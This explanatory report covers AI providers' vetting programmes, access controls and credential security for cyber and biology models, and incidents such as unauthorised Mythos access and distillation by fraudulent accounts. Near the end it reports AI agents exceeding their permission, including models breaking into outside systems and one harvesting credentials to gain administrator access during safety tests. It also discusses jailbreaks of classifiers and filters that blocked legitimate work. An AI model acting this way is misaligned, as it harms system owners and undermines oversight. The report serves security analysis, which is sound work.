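The hospital's security team would normally apply as an organisation, and the rules for individual accounts would not cover it. Advanced Account Security is not available for company-managed accounts. The organisation uses its own sign-in system instead, so its protection against phishing depends partly on how well it runs that system. Yubico says organisations can meet OpenAI's standards by adding hardware keys to their sign-in systems.

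OpenAI approves the organisation, which then decides which of its people and programs get access. OpenAI recommends leaving Daybreak off by default and turning it on only for the staff roles that need it. For software that uses the API, an organisation owner has to enable Daybreak separately for each named project. The default project is not eligible, and someone who owns only a project can't change the setting.

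The hospital could therefore turn Daybreak on for a project that tests its own servers and leave it off for the chatbot that answers patients. OpenAI forbids using it in the chatbot anyway, since members may not pass Daybreak on to customers or other outsiders. If the hospital suspected a problem with the testing project, it could turn Daybreak off there without waiting for OpenAI. This can take about 15 minutes to take effect, and a change to a staff role can take about 10.

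The organisation also needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies the organisation's security arrangements before granting access. API requests must come from an internet address on an *allowlist*, a list of addresses approved in advance. Someone who stole the hospital's API key and used it from home would get an error, but a thief working through one of the hospital's own computers would not. With short-lived machine credentials, a copied credential would at least expire.

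Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing if they want GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak approval does not include a no-retention agreement, so a hospital that needs one must request it separately.

The strictest published sign-in rule thus applies to individuals, who can usually get only Blue, while organisations can get the strongest model. This makes sense if a company protects its accounts better than a lone researcher does, as many do, but a company also has more people who might misuse the access.

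### Four losses

The table compares the controls across four kinds of loss. The hardware key column applies to individual accounts, and the allowlist column applies only to organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

| What goes wrong | Hardware key | Logging out all devices | Address allowlist | Monitoring and remaining refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief learns the password | Stops the thief, because the account no longer accepts a password | Unnecessary, because the thief never gets in | Stops API requests from outside approved addresses | A backstop |
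| A thief takes the hardware key | May not stop the thief until the owner removes the key from the account | Ends the thief's sessions, but works only until the next sign-in if the key is still registered | Stops API requests from outside approved addresses | May reveal unusual use |
| A thief takes a signed-in laptop | Does not help until the session ends | Cuts off the thief within about 30 minutes | Fails if the laptop can still connect through the organisation's network | May reveal unusual use |
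| An approved user is dishonest | Does not help | Does not help, because the user can sign in again | Does not help if the user works from an approved address | The main protection |

The second row depends on the device. Many hardware keys also require a PIN or fingerprint, and lock after too many wrong PINs. Someone who finds or steals such a key can do little with it unless they have watched the owner enter the PIN, in which case they can sign in.

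The last row is the hardest case for OpenAI because every login is genuine. OpenAI requires members to promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test, and it monitors what they do. GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA. Some requests remain blocked even for Red. A careful insider could still describe someone else's server as the hospital's own, and the model often cannot check.

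An honest user's agent can also exceed its permission. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop an agent whose actions look unauthorised, which vetting the user and checking the key cannot do.

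### Mistakes, deadlines and excluded researchers

At some point before mid-November, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's notice does not describe the fault or give the number of accounts. A faulty identity check is worse than a lost key in one respect, because even perfect sign-in security then protects an account that OpenAI should not have approved. OpenAI could withdraw access afterwards because the model runs in the cloud, but honest members lost their access too.

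From 1 June, individuals with access to OpenAI's most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which by itself accepts passkeys stored in software. In August OpenAI announced that every individual account in Daybreak would need a hardware key from 1 September, but by November its help page gave the deadline for existing users as 1 October. OpenAI also announced on 1 September that Astra met its Critical threshold, so existing members without a hardware key apparently had another month to get one just as the models became more dangerous. The delay mattered less because OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

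Daybreak is unavailable in certain regions, applicants must be at least 18, and individuals need a paid plan. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key* reports that OpenAI was also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions when it introduced the key requirement. If an applicant fails the identity check, support staff can neither overrule the result nor explain the checks behind it, so a competent researcher who is wrongly rejected has little basis for an appeal.

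The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch found security researchers who said the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Researchers can use those models too, so Blue doesn't leave them worse equipped than the attackers. But its limits deny them much of the advantage that OpenAI's best models could give them, and independent researchers who want more access have no ordinary way to apply for Red.

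That lead may be short. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and expected them to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

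## Anthropic's verification programmes for Mythos models

Anthropic gives vetted users the same model as everyone else and loosens the filters around it, whereas OpenAI trained some of its models specially for vetted defenders. Anthropic sells the fully filtered version as Claude Fable and the less filtered one as Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model.

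### One model under two names

The first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, had no public counterpart. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. By June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements.

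Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed the same month. Classifiers check requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. At launch, Anthropic passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told the user. Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5, which had no cyber classifiers. Anthropic also planned to give biologists access to the model without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber classifiers.

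This lets Anthropic train one model and change a user's access without changing the weights. But the filters run outside the model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

A Fable user who could reliably get past the classifiers would also have much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. An outside bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

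The filters somewhat reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The two models have identical weights, so the gap presumably comes from tasks that the filters sent to Opus.

Rerouting is useful only while the fallback model is much weaker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that the fallback at launch, Opus 4.8, could not complete the high-risk requests. Opus has since improved quickly. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1 had scored 78.3%. It also beat Mythos 5.1 at designing proteins. Sending a dangerous request to an unfiltered Opus 5.5 would therefore withhold very little. Opus and Sonnet, a smaller model, have their own cyber classifiers,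 and Anthropic's verification programmes now cover all three families. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, flagged cyber tasks still went to Opus 4.8, while biology tasks went to the newer Opus 5.

### False alarms and hidden limits

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some users were interrupted more than others. A novelist might never be interrupted, while Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost every biology question, including many about symptoms and lab results.

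In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail and asking experts for comments. They then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to Opus fell by about 85% in testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so professional biologists gained little.

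In September, cyber interruptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, fell by an average of about 60% per session. This was partly because Anthropic started to let Fable look for vulnerabilities. Fable still wasn't allowed to write exploits for them, so the hospital's request for a React exploit would still have gone to Opus. Neither percentage measures how often the filters still stop legitimate work or how many harmful requests they miss.

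The loudest complaints at launch were that Fable 5 restricted help with developing leading language models without telling users when it did so. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The company soon apologised and made the limit visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The explanation is plausible, but a user who gets a worse answer without being told may rely on it, and an honest user who doesn't know about the restriction has no reason to apply for access.

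Early applicants to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's scheme for security professionals, could find harmless requests blocked and prohibited ones allowed. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in April when asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic approved Helton's application within days. Its email warned that some activities, such as writing ransomware, would remain off limits, but Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for Helton. This is one person's experience of an older model and a much simpler programme, but it shows that approval can loosen restrictions more than the provider intends.

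### Three tiers of cyber access

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers. All of them include Mythos and recent Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives these terms as of December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids or bank transfer networks |
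| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity and describe their security work. An individual shows a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, stores the document and selfie, and Anthropic doesn't keep them on its own systems. An organisation also gives its address and registration number.

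Red Team applicants must show that they do offensive testing. A company with its own testers needs proof of a serious security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply either its testers' certifications, public evidence of their work or a redacted test report. A security firm can qualify with one public proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Smaller firms without such proof can offer a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about their services and a recent client reference or report.

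Much of this evidence shows that applicants are skilled and have a reputation to lose. Criminals can be skilled too, and a firm with real clients can employ a dishonest tester, so Anthropic also sets conditions on how members work. Both higher tiers require background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and a login that resists phishing, such as the hardware keys in OpenAI's programme. Applicants declare that they have these controls. Specialized Access also requires malware protection and a single company-wide login system.

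The hospital's team could get Defense Access to check whether its React patch works. If Claude still refused to write the exploit, the team would need the Red Team tier, and a small hospital probably has no red team to name. The hospital could hire a testing firm, but the firm would have to join the programme itself.

Even members of the highest tier may not use Claude for extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also warns that approved users will sometimes find legitimate work blocked.

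### The government's part in the top tier

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access in depth. The applicant has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents it from doing. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant, since most operators only need to defend their systems. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for current models.

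An October version of Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including the risk that somebody diverts the capability to other uses and the risk that someone, such as a foreign authority, could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

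These reasons concern who might control the access later, which a passport or company registration cannot show. An honest power company in a country whose government has broad powers over business could pass every identity check and still be a risk. Rejecting the company also leaves its grid less well tested. Giving the US government a part in the review makes foreign operators depend on its decision, much as a licensed chip would.

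### Work for customers

By default, members may use the programme only on their own code, products and infrastructure, or for independent bug hunting. They need separate approval for each service or product they offer to customers, and can lose access if they start offering one without approval.

Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the member's staff operate Claude and the customer gets only a reviewed result, such as a report. It also accepts some defensive products that run Claude in the background, if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

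Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that someone with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less to work with. Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, has used Mythos since August without letting customers prompt it. A customer chooses a codebase to scan and gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes.

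A list of unpatched flaws is still valuable to an attacker. Claude Security is for code the customer owns, which limits the danger, but someone who steals a customer's login might get such a list for that customer's code.

### Thirty days of records

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse, including attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. It says that it will not train new models on this data and that it logs each time a staff member views it. Some organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt, but only for internal work.

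The *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* system, which was not yet generally available in early December, would put the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring would continue, but by default the customer's own staff would do any human review. This suits a hospital that must protect patients' data. It is less reassuring if someone on the customer's staff misuses the model, because the reviewer may be that person or a colleague.

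### Credentials for programs

A hospital might have a program that sends new code to Claude every night and identifies itself with an API key. Ordinary keys can work indefinitely and tend to end up in configuration files and build logs, where a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place.

Members with Defense Access may use API keys only if the keys expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use them at all. The application rules for the higher tiers still mention replacing keys every seven days, but the settings in Claude Console, Anthropic's control panel for developers, already require those users to turn keys off.

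Anthropic recommends *workload identity federation* instead, which it released generally in June. The hospital already has a system that tells its machines apart, perhaps one run by its cloud provider. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how to use that system to log in to Claude:

1. An administrator tells Anthropic which identity system to trust and writes a rule, for example that the nightly scanner may act as a particular *service account*, an account for a program.
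2. When the scanner starts, the identity system gives it a signed statement of which program it is.
3. The scanner sends that statement to Anthropic, naming the rule it wants to use. Anthropic checks the signature with the identity system's public key and compares the statement with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token. The scanner sends the token with each request and repeats the exchange shortly before it expires.

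The administrator can set the token to last between one minute and 24 hours. The June instructions give a default of one hour, while the guided set-up in a later version of Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* pre-fills a value of ten minutes. A token also cannot last more than twice the time left on the identity system's statement, although this limit is never less than one minute.

Suppose a thief copies one of these credentials at a random moment and nobody notices. If a credential lasts *L* hours, the thief has *L*/2 hours left on average. The 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed in the UK institute's test can serve as a yardstick. When *L* is more than 15.4, the chance that the stolen credential lasts long enough is

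1 − 15.4/*L*.

| Stolen credential | Longest time left | Average time left | Chance of at least 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day API key | 168 hours | 84 hours | 91% |
| 24-hour token | 24 hours | 12 hours | 36% |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | None |
| Ten-minute token | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | None |

The one-hour token gives a thief 1/168 as much time as a seven-day key. A thief with a seven-day key would probably have time for the whole attack, while one with an hour-long token would have to steal several in a row. Half an hour is still enough for a shorter job, such as a single exploit, and a prepared thief could send many requests at once.

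The calculation also holds only if the thief took just the token. Someone who controls the hospital's scanner can request a new token whenever the old one expires, so the short lifetime gives no protection until the hospital cuts that machine off. Anthropic cautions that the scheme is only as secure as the identity system behind it. A careless rule can also let in far more programs than the administrator intended.

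A more ordinary mistake is to leave an old API key on the machine. Anthropic's software checks for a key before it tries federation and, if it finds one, uses it without warning. The hospital could believe it had moved to hourly tokens while its scanner still used the old key. Administrators have to remove the key everywhere the program runs, confirm which credential the program is using, and then revoke the key.

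Federation also makes it easier to trace a theft. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), each program can have its own service account, and the audit log records each request under that account. If ten programs share one API key, the log can't show which one lost it.

### Going over the limit

In Claude Console, an administrator turns on the programme for selected *workspaces*, which are divisions of the organisation's account with their own members. Workspaces are much like the projects in OpenAI's programme, and the default one is likewise ineligible.

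The limits of 75 and 25 users include every administrator, even those who do no security work. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back within the limit. For example, a company with 72 testers and three administrators is exactly at the Red Team limit. If it appoints a fourth administrator to cover a holiday, all 72 testers lose access.

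Blocking only the newest person would enforce the limit with much less disruption. Suspending everyone gives the organisation a strong reason to remove people who have left, which matters because a thief could take over any unnecessary account. But it is a harsh way to fail closed, since the organisation may discover its mistake in the middle of a real attack. A hostile administrator gains little from the rule because they can turn off the programme anyway.

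Large organisations on the Enterprise plan assign access by staff role. The smaller Team plan gives access to everybody in the organisation, so a ten-person company with two security specialists would also unlock the capability for the other eight employees.

### Approval through other companies' clouds

Many customers use Claude through a cloud account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Anthropic has to connect each account to the organisation it approved.

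The organisation creates an Anthropic account and then links its cloud account. On Amazon, it enters its account number, and an administrator must create a special role. On Google, it enters a project identifier and runs a command. On Microsoft, it sets up a Claude model and then runs commands for its subscription. Once Anthropic has checked the link and approved the application, the organisation turns on its tier for each linked account. Mythos becomes available about five working days after approval.

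Linking the hospital's account requires administrative control, so someone who knows only the account number can't do it. But a thief who has taken over an administrator's cloud login could meet that requirement.

The cloud companies also affect how well Anthropic can monitor members. On one of Google's services, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location they use. The programme normally requires people at Anthropic to review automated warnings, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet allow this, so for now it is open only to organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from data retention. Organisations without an exemption, even those willing to share their records, have to wait or use Anthropic's other service on Amazon.

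If someone steals a member's cloud account, the member can lock the thief out through the cloud company, and Anthropic can withdraw the tier. Withdrawing the tier alone leaves the thief with ordinary Claude and whatever else is in the account.

### Access for life scientists

The Cyber Verification Program does not loosen the biology filters, so cyber defenders who want help with virology have to apply separately. In August, Anthropic still limited professional work in biology and chemistry to Opus models, but it had begun to enrol the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Through this programme, biologists and drug developers can now apply to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with filters designed for professional research, though their cyber filters remain on.

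The better model could help them considerably. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 targets, an early step in making many drugs, and had outside organisations test them. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically in the field.

Some of the same abilities could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on the outer shells of adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy. It outperformed sophisticated protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell's assembly. Gene therapists need such predictions to improve treatments, but the same ability could contribute to the design of a dangerous virus.

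OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, which leaves an independent biologist with no obvious way to join. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security controls and planned use of the model.

Anthropic announced in June that it would run its own drug programmes, so drug companies that need Mythos are applying to a possible competitor. The government's involvement does not remove this conflict of interest, because Anthropic still supplies the model and sets the filters. Anthropic's protein designers have used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company's head of life sciences told Reuters in September that it always weighs faster medicine against the risk of misuse.

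### Why biologists are harder to vet

Beneficial and harmful research can look the same for longer in biology than in computer security. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can therefore describe harmful work in the language of medical research.

Permission is also easier to establish in cybersecurity. The server a tester wants to attack has an owner, and the Red Team tier requires approval from someone with authority over it. Nobody can give permission for work on a pandemic virus on behalf of the people it might infect. A biologist can show employment, training and a suitable laboratory, but these show that the biologist can do the work safely, and they also make a dishonest biologist more dangerous.

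Monitoring is also weaker for biology than for cyberattacks. If an agent uses Claude to attack a bank, the attack itself may appear in the requests that Anthropic can see. But a biologist can take an answer into a laboratory and do the rest there months later, when it is too late for withdrawing the account to stop the work.

Some of the most worrying applicants would have excellent credentials. US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could apply through a real institute with qualified staff, and even a good check for impostors would not flag the application.

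Accepting several kinds of evidence, as the Red Team tier does for security firms, would make strict vetting easier on competent scientists at small or poor institutions.

### Managed access to biological AI tools

Many of the AI systems biologists use are specialised tools rather than chatbots. These tools predict the shape of a protein or propose a new DNA sequence, and their developers often publish the weights. Under *managed access*, a risky tool would stay on controlled servers, and each user would get only the functions their work justifies.

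Safeguards for language models were developed earlier than those for biological design tools. *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024), published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted that developers were already testing chatbots for harmful biological answers, while built-in safeguards for design tools were still largely an idea.

Open-source tools that already exist limit what any new scheme can do. Anthropic recently used Mythos 5.1 to speed up seven open-source protein and genomics models, with 6 million to 40 billion parameters. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model, and the smallest would fit easily on a laptop. Mythos also designed its proteins with open-source tools, so a filter on Mythos would deny outsiders its skill in using them, but outsiders could still run the tools without it. An attacker could try using a weaker open-weight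 language model instead of Mythos.

Researchers have also proposed controlling the data needed to train more dangerous tools. They would sort biological data by how much each type is likely to add to worrying capabilities, and restrict access to the riskier types more tightly before they become generally available. A thief could then recover less of the dangerous knowledge from a tool trained without those data, as with the language models trained without virology papers.

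This would leave most biological data open, which is a considerable advantage over restricting every tool. But the proposed categories still need testing. Overly broad controls would keep vaccine researchers from data they need, and if the controls miss a dangerous dataset, it may already be on thousands of computers before anyone notices.

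## Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview and other lost credentials

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, although Anthropic had reserved the model for selected organisations. Six months later Anthropic introduced its three tiers of cyber access, which include some rules that would have made this unauthorised use harder.

Anthropic had decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It announced the model on 7 April, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They reportedly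 got in by combining one member's contractor access with a guess about where Anthropic hosted the model.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Most of the story comes from one anonymous person who spoke to Bloomberg. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces the longest passages of Bloomberg's report.

| Point | Who says so | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
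| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | The group | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg; Anthropic said only that it was investigating |
| Access began on 7 April | Bloomberg's source | Documents that Bloomberg saw |
| Access came through a contractor | Bloomberg's source | Anthropic referred to "one of our third-party vendor environments" without naming the vendor |
| The group ran no cybersecurity prompts | Bloomberg's source | None published |
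| The group could use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source | None published |
| The activity did not spread beyond the vendor or affect Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic | It had found no evidence of either, but was still investigating |

The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model that day, but it doesn't show what they had done with it over the previous two weeks. The source said they gave it tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid being noticed by Anthropic. That motive makes the claim more believable, but the group also had reason to sound harmless, and Anthropic would need the prompts to check it.

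The word "leaked" is misleading in the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The group could send requests to the model, but nobody has reported that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing a login. The article quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The incident makes it more likely that a capable state could have got in, but Lindner offered no evidence that one did.

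The Next Web argued that the incident strengthened the case of officials who doubted Anthropic's control of its technology during its court fight with the Pentagon. The connection is loose, because the Pentagon complained that Anthropic might have too much control over a model on military networks, whereas in April Anthropic had too little control over a model on a contractor's network.

According to the business technology site VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed by late April how the group got in, whether the group still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation by early December.

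### Which check failed

The contractor and their login both seem to have been genuine. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with this person's credentials. It is unclear whether the other members logged in themselves or passed their requests to the contractor. If they shared the login, authentication failed too, because the system treated several people as one user.

The larger failure was in authorisation. The contractor had permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models, and in practice this permission also gave access to a model reserved for selected partners. A separate list of accounts approved for Mythos Preview would have blocked the group even if it had known exactly where to find the model.

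Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, recommends addresses that outsiders cannot predict. These might have slowed the group down, but a secret address is a poor substitute for checking each user's permission. Every authorised user has to know the address, and it ends up in their programs and logs. Anthropic also can't withdraw it from one person without moving the model to a new address for everyone.

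Detection was the last chance to limit the damage. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists, though it did not say so. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests would have found little if the group really was building websites. A better alarm would be triggered by the first successful request from any account not on the approved list, whatever the request contained.

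Lindner thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, whether deliberately or by mistake (an illustrative figure). If these lapses are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* people is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For 25 people this is about 2.5%, for 1,000 it is 63%, and for 5,000 it is over 99%.

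Anthropic kept adding organisations, and about 200 had access by June, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If each had 25 users, the limit later set for the top tier, there would be about 5,000 users in total. Such a limit helps each organisation keep track of its own staff, but the provider should still expect a lapse somewhere every year and plan to catch it.

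### Controls that would have helped

Anthropic's rule that administrators must turn on a tier for selected workspaces addresses the April failure most directly. Under that rule, an account approved for testing other models would not get access to Mythos unless an administrator had turned it on for that account's workspace.

Underhill also recommends *just-in-time access*, which grants a permission only for as long as a task needs it. Under this approach, the contractor would have had access to one named model for one job and lost it when the job ended. This works well for evaluators, whose work comes in short projects, but somebody has to approve access for each one.

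Short-lived credentials and hardware security keys would have helped much less, because a contractor who still has the job can log in again, even for friends. The company-controlled devices and limits on network traffic that Anthropic now requires for Red Team Access would have made sharing harder, if the contractor's employer actually had them in place.

Keeping prompts for 30 days would have let Anthropic check whether any of the group's prompts concerned hacking. The group had been using the model for 14 days when Bloomberg published its report, so all its prompts would still have been on file.

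These rules were written for customers, but the April group came in through a company that tested models for Anthropic. A developer that vets its customers strictly but gives its suppliers a general login leaves the easier route open. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) similarly notes that the group used well-known techniques and that vendors and contractors are a persistent risk.

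### Stolen keys for resale

The April group apparently wanted to play with a new model, but other people take credentials to make money. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139, which collected publicly exposed customer credentials. The network used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, changed what the services would do, and sold access along with instructions for making forbidden content, such as sexual images of celebrities.

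Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which then let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Resale makes a stolen key harder to deal with. If a thief resells access through the hospital's API key, the requests appear to come from the hospital, and the buyers may never see the key. When the hospital cancels it, the reseller can switch to another stolen key without the buyers noticing. Microsoft could disrupt the business by seizing the website, without first finding every key. It had used the same tactic against abusers of Cobalt Strike.

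An unusually high bill can warn the owner that a key has been stolen. A hospital that normally spends $500 a month on a model will probably notice an invoice for $20,000, but it is much less likely to notice an extra $20. A spending limit on each key would restrict a reseller's profits even before anyone spots the theft, although it could also cut off the hospital's own work during an emergency.

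### Networks of false accounts

Someone who copies a model through fraudulent accounts does not need to steal credentials, so no victim receives an unexpected bill. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

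That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which many honest users exceed. A limit on each account would not have helped much. If Anthropic had allowed every account only 1,000 exchanges, 24,000 accounts could still have collected 24 million, well above the total it reported. The limit would have to apply to each customer, but accounts opened by one customer under thousands of false names appear to belong to different people.

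Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts. This was difficult because the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network could replace it.

Copiers also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a provider takes a week to recognise a new network of accounts, copiers could extract a great deal in that time.

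Stricter identity checks would make each false account more expensive. If passing a check cost the copier an illustrative $10 per account in forged papers or hired names, 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, which a large company could easily afford. Checks also do little if customers can avoid them by buying access elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing for its stock market listing that customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

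### The October 2026 incidents

In October, Cathedral, a startup that develops cyber operations for the US government, broke into software used in Anthropic's offices as part of a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in Anthropic's systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

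The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not access the model weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising *The Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and that there was no sign of anyone else exploiting the flaws. This was a much better response than in April, but the activity was also easier to detect, since software agents searching through personnel files look stranger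 than a contractor asking a model to build a website.

The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal practice. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

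Anthropic's separation of its business systems from its model weights seems to have held. But an intruder can learn from internal messages which systems matter and who has access to them, and the April group's guess shows how useful a little inside knowledge can be.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

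The same filing describes another mistake by an outside company, a testing partner that left internet access on despite instructions to turn it off. Four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during safety tests that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system, and collected more credentials there. The system accepted the password because it was genuine, as it would have if a human thief had entered it. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

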